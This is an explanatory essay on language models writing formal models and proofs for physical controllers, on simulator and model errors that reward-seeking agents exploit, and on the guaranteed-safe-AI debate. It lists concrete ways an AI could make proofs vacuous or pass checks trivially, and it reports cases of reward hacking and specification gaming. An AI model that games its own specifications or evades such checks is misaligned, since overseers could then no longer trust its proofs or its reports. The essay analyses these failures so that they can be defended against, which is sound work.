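Before a verifier can check a controller, someone has to write a formal model of the machine and then a proof or certificate. Both jobs have traditionally required experts, but language models can now do much of the work, which makes formal grading of physical tasks far cheaper. The new risk is that an AI system could write the model that a verifier uses to grade it.

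### GPT-5 as a proof writer

In 2026 Kabra and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to KeYmaera X and gave it five theorems that the prover's own automation could not prove. GPT-5 found proofs for all five, for a total of $55.

| System | What the theorem requires | Calls to GPT-5 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | Both populations stay above a minimum | 233 | $15.60 |
| Train with air brakes | The train stops in time, although its air brakes take time to build up force | 150 | $12.20 |
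| Nuclear plant coolant | The coolant absorbs enough heat by a deadline without exceeding a discharge limit | 153 | $12.70 |
| Chemical reactor | The temperature stays below a limit, whatever the controller does | 80 | $5.70 |
| Coupled oscillators | The sum of two positions stays below a limit | 103 | $8.80 |

GPT-5 starts by analysing the formula, noting who controls which action and how the system behaves in different situations. Then a loop begins:

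1. GPT-5 proposes a proof script in KeYmaera X's tactic language. The prompt includes a guide to that language, which has few published examples to learn from.
2. KeYmaera X runs the script. If the script completes the proof, the loop ends. Otherwise the prover's output shows where the script got stuck.
3. GPT-5 writes a summary of the proof so far, what it has learned and what to try next. The summary replaces the previous one and goes into the next proposal.

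When Kabra and colleagues replaced the summaries with the complete list of earlier scripts and their results, GPT-5 proved only the theorems about the reactor and the oscillators. They allowed two rounds of four parallel attempts per theorem and limited each round to $12, because GPT-5's reasoning tended to drift beyond that point. GPT-5 found the predator-prey proof only in the second round. It found the coolant proof, which had taken a human expert three days, in the first round, within 47 minutes and for about $7.

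### Predators, prey and an exact balance

In the predator-prey problem, a forest department has to keep both species above minimum numbers. The prey *x* and the predators *y* follow these equations:

*x′ = ax − bxy*

*y′ = dxy − gy*

Prey multiply at rate *a* and die when they meet predators. Predators multiply by eating prey and otherwise die off at rate *g*. The department can release more animals of either species, but an opponent decides how long it must wait before it can do so again, and how often the process repeats. The theorem therefore uses dGL, the two-player logic.

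Left alone, the two populations rise and fall in cycles, so a long wait could take either of them below its minimum. GPT-5's proof uses the one point where births and deaths cancel out, *x* = *g*/*d* and *y* = *a*/*b*. With *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.01, *d* = 0.001 and *g* = 0.2, this point is 200 prey and 40 predators. If the forest has 160 prey and 33 predators, the department releases 40 prey and 7 predators. Both rates of change are then zero, so the populations stay the same however long the opponent makes the department wait.

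The loop invariant is that each population lies between its minimum and its balance value. A population can't exceed its balance value, because the department can add animals but not remove them. GPT-5 had to find this invariant, work out how many animals to release, and choose a rarely used proof rule, since the usual one for differential equations doesn't immediately apply. The finished script has 49 lines, several of which introduce the fact that 1 = 1 to get around a bug that stopped KeYmaera X from applying a valid rule.

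The proof is correct, but the strategy is idealised because the department has to hit the balance exactly. That requires perfect counts, perfect knowledge of all four rates and sometimes a fraction of an animal. After a small error, the populations start to cycle again. If the minimum equals the balance value, which the theorem allows, any error eventually leads to a violation. GPT-5 used only what the researchers' model permits.

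Kabra and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to design the control rules. A user describes the desired strategy in ordinary English, and a program works backwards from the goal, calculating what must be true before each step. The program handles simple steps by algebra. GPT-5 guesses the conditions for loops, differential equations and free choices, and Z3 or KeYmaera X checks each guess. If the check fails, GPT-5 either tries the proof loop or goes back and changes an earlier guess. This method solved four of the five problems within four attempts and $10 each, while the coolant problem used up its budget. Without these two ways of recovering from a failed check, the method solved two.

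For this task, the researchers removed some of the starting assumptions, so GPT-5 also had to supply part of the theorem. In the predator-prey problem, it correctly added that neither population may start above its balance value. When Kabra and colleagues left out the initial planning step, GPT-5 produced verified rules for three problems, but one set did not follow the strategy the user had asked for. The verifier could not detect this because the formula did not include the user's request.

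### Translating physics problems into dGL

In *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can write the formal model itself. They asked for a dGL model of each of 20 difficult problems about moving objects from undergraduate physics courses. The prompt contained up to four solved examples. If KeYmaera X could not parse the answer, the language model had up to three chances to repair it.

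Every problem had a known solution, which the researchers used to check whether the physics was right. Their checker works backwards through the dGL model and calculates the exact condition under which the formula is true. If the model describes the problem correctly, that condition should be equivalent to the known solution. Correct syntax is little evidence of correct physics, and comparing the answer with a reference model wouldn't work because the same motion has many correct descriptions.

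With five attempts per problem, o3, OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time, succeeded on 70 per cent of problems, GPT-4.1 on 45 per cent and GPT-4o on 20 per cent. Without solved examples, GPT-4o failed on every problem.

No language model solved the remaining six problems, but the checker was at least partly to blame. In each case the best answer might have been correct, and the checker could not tell:

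- Two problems ask for an optimum, such as the launch angle at which a boat drifts least. The dGL model is a contest in which one player names an angle and the other tries to find a better one, which gives the checker too many sequences of events to work through.
- Two have equations that aren't polynomials. In one, three drones start at the corners of a triangle and chase each other in a spiral until they crash. The usual equations contain a square root, which the checker can't handle automatically.
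- Two have complicated motion. One has three phases, including one in which the acceleration changes with time. The checker gave up on a calculation after three minutes.

Kabra and colleagues suggest improving the checker and teaching language models to write physical models that are easier to check, for example by using polar coordinates. A training reward for passing the checker would also encourage this. But changing coordinates, which preserves the physics, would earn the same reward as leaving out air resistance, which doesn't, unless the known solution exposed the difference.

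### A journey that takes no time

One problem shows how a reasonable-looking model can make a proof worthless. An object covers half of a distance at speed *v*₀. It spends half of the remaining time at speed *v*₁ and the other half at *v*₂. The task is to find its mean speed, and the known solution is

*v_avg = 2v₀(v₁ + v₂) / (2v₀ + v₁ + v₂)*

With speeds of 20, 40 and 20 metres per second, the mean is 24. A first version of the dGL model describes the journey like this:

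1. The object moves at *v*₀ for any length of time. The model then records its position as the half-distance, `d_h := x`.
2. The object moves at *v*₁ for any length of time, which the model records as *t_h*.
3. The object moves at *v*₂ for any length of time. By the end, *t* is the total time spent in steps 2 and 3.
4. Two tests follow. The total time must be twice the recorded time (*t* = 2*t_h*), and the final position must be twice the half-distance (*x* = 2*d_h*).

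Meanwhile, a second object travels at the constant speed *v_avg*. The formula has the form ⟨*α*⟩*P*, so it is true if at least one run of the journey passes both tests and ends with the two objects in the same place.

In one suitable run, every phase lasts zero seconds. The final position, the half-distance and both times are then zero, so the model passes both tests. The second object hasn't moved either, so the two objects are in the same place whatever *v_avg* is. The formula is therefore always true, and KeYmaera X could accept a valid proof of it with a mean speed of 24 or 1,000 metres per second.

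This happens because the assignment in step 1 lets the player who runs the journey choose how long it is. Setting the half-distance beforehand and replacing the assignment with a test, `?d_h = x`, repairs the model. If the half-distance is 600 metres, the object now has to travel 600 metres before step 2 can start.

Even then, the checker found a difference from the known solution. This time the textbook was incomplete, because its formula holds only if the distance isn't zero and both *v*₀ and *v*₁ + *v*₂ are positive. Once the dGL model included these assumptions, it matched the textbook's formula.

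Safety theorems of the form [*α*]*P* become vacuous in the opposite way, when the model has no runs to check. A vacuity check should therefore confirm that realistic runs exist for [*α*]*P*, and rule out trivial runs for ⟨*α*⟩*P*.

The checker also requires a minimum number of variables to change, in this case two, since both position and time should change. This rejects a "model" in which nothing moves and the final condition states the answer. A language model could easily evade this requirement by solving the problem informally, changing two irrelevant variables and then stating the answer. The researchers did not train the language models in this study on the checker's results, so the models had no incentive to do this.

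### What a reward for proofs would encourage

As proofs become easier to find, the existence of a proof is weaker evidence about the physical system. Ammann makes this point in ARIA's programme thesis, arguing that when AI systems can produce proofs at scale, people still mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions. An AI system that writes the model and earns reward for proofs about it therefore has an incentive to write a model that makes the proofs easy.

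The braking train offers plenty of ways to do this:

| Change | Effect on the proof | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Set the braking rate to 3 metres per second squared instead of 0.8 | At 20 metres per second, the train needs 67 metres to stop instead of 250 | Brake tests |
| Add "the train is before the signal" to the conditions on its motion | The model has no runs in which the train passes the signal | Removing the brakes: the proof still works |
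| Assume that the train is both moving and standing still at the start | No starting state remains to check | A search for one state that meets all the assumptions |
| Give the controller tests that no action can pass | Every run that reaches the controller ends there, discarded | Trying to prove that some action is always available |
| Prove only that the train never rolls backwards | The result is true even if the train passes the signal | Testing the specification on a controller that never brakes |

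KeYmaera X could accept a proof in every row, because each theorem is true of the model as written. The change in the second row is particularly easy to miss because Qian and Mitsch's train model has a legitimate condition in the same place, that the speed is never negative. A reader needs some knowledge of dL to see why that condition is harmless while the one in the second row removes the whole problem.

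In software, training already produces this kind of behaviour. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a language model to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 out of 1. But Tan read some of the answers and found that the language model had met some specifications trivially. One specification required only that the result be at least zero, and the language model returned zero. Another contained a function that already computed the answer, and the language model called it.

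Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the tasks in a larger collection and kept 1,149 of 2,334, removing many with weak or revealing specifications. In a new training run on these tasks, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247. The specifications in both runs came with the tasks, so the language model could exploit only existing weaknesses, whereas an AI system that writes its own specifications can introduce new weaknesses.

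Changing a model of a physical system to make the system easier to control can also look like good engineering. *UPPAAi* (Dolog, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) connected Claude to UPPAAL, a model checker for systems in which timing matters, and let it write both models and specifications. In one session, a user wanted a controller that would keep the water in a storm-water pond high without letting it overflow. The first controller kept the water close to the minimum level of 1 metre, because the heaviest rain in the model brought in three times as much water as the outlet could release. Doubling the outlet's capacity in the model raised the average level by 24 centimetres and made overflows about a fifth as severe. This is useful design advice if the pond hasn't been built, but for an existing pond the improved result would depend on an outlet that isn't there. An AI system that was rewarded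 for the controller's performance and free to edit the model would have an incentive to make the same change.

Sometimes no assumption is obviously wrong. In another case, Dolog and colleagues examined a schedule for sending messages over a network. When each device in the model had its own steady clock error, the schedule tolerated errors of up to two time units. When every event had an independent timing error, the model showed missed deadlines even with perfect clocks. UPPAAL can calculate the consequences of either description, but only measurements of the actual devices can show which one fits.

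The verifier did catch mistakes in Claude's reasoning about a given model. Claude predicted that a clock error of three units would cause a missed deadline with a probability of 1 in 64. UPPAAL's simulations gave about 3 per cent, and an exhaustive search found a second failing case, so the correct probability was 2 in 64.

### Checks against easy models

One defence, advised by Dolog and colleagues, is to trust a property only after it has failed on a deliberately broken version of the model. Their example is a conveyor belt where a piston should push black boxes off and let red ones pass. The original model had one timer, so a second black box reset it and the first box went past the piston. Claude gave each box its own timer, and UPPAAL confirmed that the belt now sorted correctly. With four timers for five black boxes, the check failed again, so the specification does depend on the timers.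 This test finds specifications that can't fail, but it doesn't show that boxes on the real belt move at the speed in the model.

Another defence is to give the physical model and the proof separate authors. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes Lyapunov and barrier functions for physical systems, along with a controller where one is needed. The equations of motion, the unsafe region and the limits on the controls are fixed in advance. A program derives the conditions that the functions have to meet, so the language model can't choose easier ones. Most conditions go to automated solvers first, and any that the solvers can't settle then go to Lean. The other conditions go straight to Lean. In Lean, the language model writes only the body of each proof. An audit then rejects proofs that are unfinished or use axioms beyond Lean's standard ones.

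The method verified 81 of 105 systems, compared with 63 when the language model made a single proposal without feedback. It also solved 8 of 10 systems that *BarrierBench* (2025), an earlier test of language models on barrier functions, had left unsolved. Keeping the conditions fixed matters even when no AI system is looking for shortcuts. Cao and colleagues compared their method with five existing tools, some of which loosen the conditions, for example by leaving out a small region around the target. Of the 51 systems that at least one tool supported, the tools together verified 19 by their own standards, but only 11 of those results held under the full conditions. The new method verified 40 of the 51.

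This separation protects the proof but not the equations, which someone still has to write. If a second AI system writes or reviews them, it may make the same mistakes as the first, as when the AI reviewers of the *AI4SLT* library repeatedly missed false statements. Projects that translate physics into Lean therefore still use people. *Lean4Physics* (2025) had experts in physics and Lean check that its theorem statements were complete. For *FormalScience* (2026), one physicist worked with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 to produce 200 physics statements with complete proofs. This cost about $50 but took the physicist a month.

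Negative examples can test specifications automatically. *SpecRL* trains a language model to write specifications for existing programs. It runs each program and changes the output to a wrong one, which a good specification should reject. Half of the maximum reward depends on the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects, and the model can earn this half only if the verifier has accepted the specification.

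Both parts were necessary. Without the negative examples, the trained model's specifications rejected 19 per cent of wrong outputs instead of 22. Without the reward for verification, they rejected 29 per cent, but the verifier accepted fewer specifications than before reinforcement learning.

The danger in a physical safety proof is usually that the physical model allows too little, unlike a weak specification, which allows too much. A model can make the proof easy by leaving out slippery rails, slow computers or gusts of wind, so the important test is whether it allows everything that really happens.

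The kinematics checker can't provide that test for a new machine, because it needs a problem that someone has already solved. But Kabra and colleagues point out that engineers can compare a physical model's predictions with measurements from test runs, which they can't do with a mathematical statement. *D-World* (2026) builds such a comparison into robot learning. Language-model agents revise an explicit model of the robot's surroundings, and the robot returns measurements after each short series of actions. The system accepts a revision only if it passes a replay check, then uses the updated model to plan the next actions and determine whether they may go ahead.

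A single brake test would reject a train model with a braking rate of 3. It might not reject one with a rate of 0.8, which is correct on dry rails but twice the true value on wet leaves. An AI system that wrote the model and also chose the test runs could pass by testing only on dry rails, so someone else needs to choose the conditions.

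## How errors in the model become errors in the reward

A wrong number in a formal model affects everything that engineers derive from it. The proof, the monitor and the reward all come from the same equations, so comparing them with one another won't expose the mistake. For example, Qian and Mitsch assume that the train approaching a lower speed limit can brake at 3 metres per second squared, but the real brakes might achieve only 2.

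### A train with weaker brakes than its model

The train is travelling at 22 metres per second and should be down to 11 at the sign. Its agent earns reward for speed, so it has learned to begin full braking at the last moment the monitor allows, 64.9 metres before the sign. Braking at a rate *b* takes 2*b* off the square of the speed for every metre travelled, which gives the speed at the sign:

*In the model: √(22² − 2 × 3 × 64.9) ≈ 9.7 metres per second*

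*In reality: √(22² − 2 × 2 × 64.9) ≈ 15 metres per second*

The train therefore passes the sign at about 54 km/h, where the limit is 40, but the monitor detects no problem. The table shows the monitor's safety margin if it reads the agent's commanded acceleration, which is −3 throughout.

| Distance to the sign (metres) | Speed in the model (metres per second) | Real speed (metres per second) | Safety margin |
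|---|---|---|---|
| 64.9 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 0 |
| 40 | 18.3 | 19.6 | +7.8 |
| 20 | 14.6 | 17.4 | +14.1 |
| 0 | 9.7 | 15.0 | +15.0 |

The margin grows as the danger to the train increases, as it also does when an agent brakes too late. If the brakes had been as strong as those in the model, the margin would have stayed at zero. Qian and Mitsch's main reward excludes positive margins, so the agent receives its full task reward at every decision. A reward that included them would be higher for the train with the failing brakes.

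The result changes if the monitor reads the measured acceleration. The formula requires −3 but the sensor measures −2, so the margin is about −1 at nearly every decision. The agent can't avoid this penalty by braking harder, but it can by starting to brake about 94 metres before the sign, because it then never gets close enough for the monitor to require full braking. Whether the agent learns to allow for weak brakes therefore depends on which acceleration the programmer feeds into the formula.

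Neither version helps if the agent trains in a simulator whose brakes also deliver 3. The commanded and measured values then agree, the simulated train slows down in time, and the mistake first appears on a real track. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey of learned robot simulators, warns that a verifier may likewise miss exactly the errors that the simulator makes.

### How far a small error can spread

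School algebra is enough to trace the error for one train and one sign. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, gives a general limit for reinforcement learning on how much a policy's value in the model can differ from its value in the world. Value means the expected sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor *γ* of 0.99, each step's reward counts 1 per cent less than the one before. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can then have a value above 100.

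The lemma allows for two kinds of error. The first, *ε*, is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next state in any one step (the total variation distance). If the brakes always grip in the model but slip at one decision in 1,000 in reality, *ε* is 0.001. The second, *δ*, is the largest error in any one reward. Then

*| value in the world − value in the model | ≤ δ/(1 − γ) + γε/(1 − γ)²*

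This is the form that Lobel and Parr (2024) call the original in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, except that their measure of the first error is twice as large, so they divide by an extra 2. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses total variation and has 2*γ* where the formula above has *γ*, which is also correct but twice as loose.

Lobel and Parr prove a better bound. The usual proof lets the model misplace a further *ε* of the probability at every step, and over a long run this adds up to more than all the probability there is. They instead track how much the model and the world still have in common. After one step, the two agree on at least 1 − *ε* of the probability, and after *t* steps on at least (1 − *ε*)ᵗ. The guaranteed safe AI framework uses the same expression to carry a guarantee from the model to the real world. If the rewards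 are exact, the bound becomes

*1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))*

With *γ* = 0.99, the numbers are as follows, out of a possible 100:

| Error per step (*ε*) | Usual bound | Lobel and Parr's bound | Most a developer can lose by adopting the model's best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 | 99.5 |

The last column is twice the one before it because the model may both overrate the policy the developer adopts and underrate the policy that is actually best.

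At an error of 0.01 per step, the usual bound rules out almost nothing. The tighter bound still allows a policy worth 100 in the model to be worth about 50 in the world, and Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this limit. An equivalent case is a train that earns one point per decision for as long as it runs. The train runs forever in the model, but in the world it has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking down permanently at each decision.

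These figures assume a short horizon. If the agent decides every 0.1 seconds, a reward ten seconds away counts for little more than a third as much as an immediate one. A ten-minute journey has 6,000 decisions. With a discount factor suited to that horizon (1 − 1/6,000), an error of 0.001 per step allows a gap of up to 86 per cent of the maximum value.

A formal model that also supplies the reward can cause errors through *δ* as well. If the monitor fails to subtract a tenth of a point at each decision, the value can be off by a further 10 points, even if the agent learns on a real train and never uses a simulator.

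For the weak brakes, however, the lemma gives no useful limit. After 0.1 seconds of full braking from 22 metres per second, the model predicts a speed of 21.7, while the real speed is 21.8. Total variation measures only how much probability the two predictions share. They share none, so *ε* is 1, just as it would be if the speeds were much further apart. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) therefore note in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that for continuous quantities such as speed, measures that account for the distance between outcomes are often preferable. The Wasserstein distance, one such measure, is 0.1 metres per second here.

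### Why training makes the error worse

An engineer usually knows a model's average error from comparing its predictions with recorded data. Training doesn't sample the model's errors evenly, because it selects the policies that score best in the model, and an error that inflates a policy's score makes that policy more likely to be selected.

Suppose an agent compares 1,000 ways of driving, each with a true value of 50 points. The model's estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The option with the highest estimate will typically be rated at about 66 points but still be worth 50. With a million options, the highest estimate will be about 74. The error is larger because the agent compared more options, although the model is just as accurate as before. If the options differ in value, one that is worth 45 points and overrated by 25 can be rated above all the better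 ones.

Training also removes the safety margin that would otherwise absorb the error. A cautious driver who begins full braking 100 metres before the sign passes it at about 9 metres per second, even with the weak brakes, and never discovers that the model was wrong. The agent that maximises speed waits until 64.9 metres because that distance is sufficient according to the model. This leaves no margin, so the whole error in the braking rate turns into excess speed.

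Dann and colleagues describe the underlying conflict. Developers usually fit a model to minimise its average prediction error, but an agent's performance depends on the worst error that the agent can exploit. A model can be 99 per cent accurate and still fail at one crucial step that the agent learns to visit again and again. They propose to judge a model by the largest gap it leaves for any policy:

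*largest value, over all policies, of | value in the world − value in the model |*

By this standard, a model may leave out anything that doesn't affect the reward. For example, it can ignore a television showing static in the background and still be perfect, even though it predicts the camera image badly. A model that gets only the value of the best policy right isn't good enough, because it could be wildly wrong about every other policy.

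The version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* averages the model's error over the states that the policy visits *in the model*. Low error on data recorded before training doesn't guarantee that this average is low, because each policy update can lead the agent into different states.

### Simulators that agents have exploited

This has happened to a simulator written by hand from well-established physics. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) looked for arrangements of solar panels that collect more energy in a day than a flat panel. A language model wrote programs that generate shapes, and a simulator scored each shape by tracing the sun's rays at six-minute intervals. The simulator came from a 2012 study, and the team had corrected several small errors in it.

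The search soon found designs about four times as efficient as a flat panel. Some of their panels hung in mid-air, so light could pass underneath. The team added a check that every panel connects to the ground through other panels. The next high scores came from slivers less than a millimetre wide and from stacks of overlapping panels. The gaps were so small that the ray-tracing code missed the material and counted the same light several times. After further patches, the best design with the same panel area as the 2012 study's "open cube" collected 2.9 per cent more energy than the cube.

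The slivers exploited rounding and the way the program cuts surfaces into pieces. A proof in dL uses exact real numbers, so it would not leave that gap. The floating panels were possible because the model had no gravity. Its optics were right, but nobody had added gravity because earlier users would not have designed a solar panel without supports. A theorem prover does not protect against such omissions. Floating panels are easy to spot in a picture, but an incorrect braking rate, such as 3 instead of 2, is not.

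Learned simulators, which predict what a robot's camera will see next, have more room for such errors. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, trained a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its handle and lift it, entirely inside a simulator learned from 16.5 hours of recorded play. Some policies earned high rewards by exploiting mistakes in the simulator or in the learned reward. The team ran those policies on the real robot and added recordings of the results to the training data. This process took seven rounds and added 4.4 hours of data.

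*WoVR* (2026) shows a typical error, in which the simulated robot grasps an object that the real robot misses with the same movement. An agent rewarded for the imagined grasp learns to repeat a movement that doesn't work. *HaWMPO* (2026) also reports that such imagined events bias the reward and can make training unstable. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* therefore recommends testing a simulator under optimisation, by checking whether a policy can exploit it and whether the simulator ranks policies in the same order as trials on the real robot do.

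Exploiting the model's errors doesn't always ruin the policy. In *PlayWorld* (2026), several policies partly collapsed into actions that made no sense in reality but scored well in the learned simulator. Many of them still worked well on the real robot, probably because an error matters only if the real robot gets into the situation where it occurs. Learning nonsense for a scene that exists only in the simulator wastes training time but does little other harm. *PlayWorld* adds the condition that imagined events must not dominate the updates that matter on real trajectories. That condition fails for a train at a speed limit, because every journey passes through the situation where the model is wrong.

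Older cases follow the same pattern. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber in which an agent learned to play the video game Doom inside a learned model of it. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming, which is impossible in the real game. In the 2020 hide-and-seek experiments, the hiders pushed ramps into a corner at an angle that made them pass through the wall, so the seekers couldn't use them.

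In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, and tested the candidates on real hardware instead of in a simulator. The best circuit scored almost perfectly, but it was a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. The test measured the output for only 2 milliseconds at a time, and the radio signals were steady enough over that period to score well. Using real hardware avoided simulator errors, but the reward was still wrong because of how the output was measured.

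### Models that allow more than one outcome

The train model goes wrong because it gives the braking rate as a single number. An engineer can instead let the rate take any value between 2 and 3, and require the safety theorem to hold for every value in that range. Such a model over-approximates the world, which means it allows everything the real train can do and probably some things it can't.

If every possible run of the real train is also a run of the model, then a theorem of the form [*α*]*P* also holds for the real train. The model does not have to specify which of these runs will occur.

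This also keeps training from exploiting errors in the agent's favour, if the grader scores each action by the worst outcome the model allows. As long as the real outcome is within the allowed range, it is at least as good as the score. A single prediction, even a very accurate one, can still err in the agent's favour.

Liveness needs more care. A theorem of the form ⟨*α*⟩*P* requires only one successful run, and a model that allows more behaviors than the real system may include a successful run that the real system cannot produce. Before using such a model to reward progress, the engineer has to prove that the train reaches its goal at every braking rate in the range, not just at one.

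Allowing for lower braking rates in the model makes the train more cautious than it needs to be when the brakes work well. For a train travelling at 22 metres per second, the table shows how far from the sign the formula for *S* requires braking to begin, depending on the lowest braking rate the model allows. The last column compares travel times up to the sign on a day when the brakes could have slowed the train at 3 metres per second squared, assuming the train brakes at the lowest rate in the model.

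| Lowest braking rate (metres per second squared) | Braking starts (metres before the sign) | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64.9 | – |
| 2 | 96.3 | 0.5 seconds |
| 1 | 190 | 2 seconds |
| 0.5 | 379 | 5 seconds |

Allowing for brakes that are a third weaker adds half a second per sign, a small delay for a guarantee that would otherwise have failed. The delay grows quickly as the model allows for even weaker brakes. If the model allowed a braking rate of zero, no speed above the new limit would be safe at any distance, and a train that had to stop could never set off.

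A range can cover causes that nobody has identified. Wet leaves, worn brake pads and a blocked sand hose all reduce the braking rate, so a low enough limit on that rate covers all three without a model of any of them. But widening a range only helps with quantities that are already in the model. Qian and Mitsch's model has only one train, so widening the range of braking rates can't account for a second train standing beyond the sign. Similarly, the solar panels floated because their model left out gravity, and wider ranges for the optical quantities would not have fixed that.

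### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Engineers who use these methods don't claim that their models are perfect. A talk by Fulton and Platzer includes a slide that reads "Accurate, analyzable models often exist!" and a later one that reads "Perfect, analyzable models don't exist!" The dispute is about whether models good enough to support a guarantee can exist for the systems that matter most in AI safety.

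The philosophers Brian Cantwell Smith and James Fetzer raised this objection in the 1980s. They argued that a proof about a program relates it to a model or an abstract machine, and that no proof can establish how these relate to the physical world. Nobody in the present dispute denies this. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees concern a model and that no model represents the world perfectly, but argues that the guarantees can still be useful. Ammann is replying to critics including Andrew Dickson, who expects at best guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

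**Simplified models.** Dickson objects that proofs will apply only to severely simplified versions of the world. Ammann replies that a model must be accurate but, with over-approximation, need not be exact. For example, the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. This is logically sound, and the train shows that it can work in practice, but the engineer still has to find a limit that reality never crosses. Ammann also mentions a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber was hard to model, but adding three springs to the model was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. This supports the weaker point that simple models can produce useful behaviour. As Ammann notes, the springs have no certified error bound, and a robot can succeed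 at table tennis while losing some points, but failing that often would be unacceptable in collision avoidance.

**Initial conditions.** Dickson also argues that a proof about the world needs detailed and complete data about its starting state. This is too strong for the train, which can brake 10 metres earlier if its position reading may be wrong by up to 10 metres. The objection is much stronger for systems in which a tiny difference at the start grows quickly, because the range of possible outcomes soon becomes too wide to be useful. Ammann concedes this, describing the approach as best suited to areas that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate.

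Dickson takes advocates to be promising failure rates of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe answers that the specification may contain probabilities, so the approach needs only a quantified limit on the risk. That is a fair reading of the framework by Dalrymple and colleagues, although a proved limit is only as reliable as the model. A dL theorem can cover journeys of any length, so the complaint about short periods is wrong as a general claim about proofs. It still has some force in practice, because every additional hour is another chance for something to happen that the model excludes. Ammann proposes verifying only a short period at a time and always keeping the system in a state from which a simpler backup controller can recover. This helps if the proof about the backup holds. With the weak brakes it might not, because a backup that assumes the same braking rate would also act too late.

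**Software and machines.** The computer that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars ran formally checked software. Dickson points out that the check covered design errors in the software but did not guarantee that the rover would land safely, or even that its transistors would work. Ammann agrees that existing verified systems took a lot of labour and are simpler than what guaranteed safe AI needs, but expects AI to reduce the labour. Dickson doubted that AI would help in time with the hardest parts, the models and specifications. Later developments partly support both views. GPT-5 now writes hybrid-systems proofs for a few dollars, and language models can formalise many textbook problems about motion, but neither ability is enough to determine how well a particular train brakes in October.

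The sides disagree most about biology. Ammann proposes to guarantee that a virus can't infect people by comparing each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and checking whether any pair could let the virus in. This wouldn't require simulating a whole body. The check would err towards caution, and Ammann accepts that it would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists can't yet account for about 40 per cent of human RNA, and predicting the interactions would require quantum chemistry.

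Ammann's test is less demanding than Hatfield-Dodds's description suggests, because it concerns only how a virus enters a cell. But it has to be right about every pair of proteins, since a single missed match would break the guarantee. Ammann admits that the full plan is too hard for current technology. The test also covers only harm from infection, and a DNA sequence that encodes a toxin can be dangerous without infecting anyone.

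Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the guaranteed safe AI framework, avoids the biology. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he suggests that a safety board list the permitted DNA sequences, and that a synthesis machine provably refuse all others. The proof then mostly concerns software that compares strings of letters, with physical protection against tampering. This is far more realistic, but the guarantee still depends on the board correctly judging which sequences are safe.

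**People.** Another commenter asked for an over-approximation of human psychology, so that a proof could rule out manipulation by an AI system. The person who replied suggested assuming that no message below a certain number of bits can harm anyone, but added that nobody knows a good value for that number. Ammann excludes chatbots and problems that depend on what individual people do. This is a large exclusion even for transport, where a pedestrian may step into the road. A model can allow for every movement a pedestrian could physically make, but then the car will barely move when there are people on the pavement.

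Hatfield-Dodds finds these exclusions frustrating. In a comment on Ammann's post, he writes that advocates limit the approach to closed, well-understood systems when discussing its feasibility, but stress the need for rigorous guarantees about advanced AI when arguing for its importance. Ammann responds that narrow applications can add up, for instance by protecting power grids and water supplies from attack. That is a reason to verify infrastructure, but it doesn't show that anyone can verify the actions of a general-purpose AI system.

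He also calls monitoring during operation an excellent idea that would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is less damaging than it sounds, because the guarantee is only that the system is safe if the world stays within the model. A monitor checks whether that condition holds, so an engineer can believe the guarantee and still want a monitor. The remark does show that "guaranteed" overstates what the method delivers, since the condition is unproven and most needs checking.

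Hatfield-Dodds's strongest demand is for a demonstration, and he regards the programme as "vaporware" until there is one. Another commenter thought this unfair because the idea was less than a year old and several projects already under way could serve as tests. ARIA has since postponed most of its work on physical systems, so the largest of those tests has not happened yet.

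## Detecting and limiting mismatch between model and world

The train with weak brakes passes its sign too fast because nothing compares its braking with the model's prediction. A model monitor makes that comparison. After every step it takes the state before the step, the chosen action and the measured state afterwards, and tests whether the equations allow the change. For a car with constant acceleration *a*, the monitor that Fulton and Platzer give comes down to two equations:

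*new speed = old speed + at*

*new position = old position + old speed × t + at²/2*

Under full braking, the model predicts that the train's speed will drop by 0.3 metres per second in a tenth of a second. The sensor measures a drop of 0.2, so the first equation does not hold and the monitor raises an alarm after one step.

### What a monitor can miss

Comparing sensor readings exactly with the model would raise alarms about healthy brakes, because no sensor is perfect. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) therefore allows each reading to be off by up to a known amount Δ. The monitor passes a step if some pair of true values within Δ of the readings would fit the model. For example, if a train's speed sensor can be off by 0.1 metres per second, a true drop of 0.3 between two readings can be measured as anything from 0.1 to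 0.5. A measured drop of 0.2 therefore passes if the model allows a drop of 0.3.

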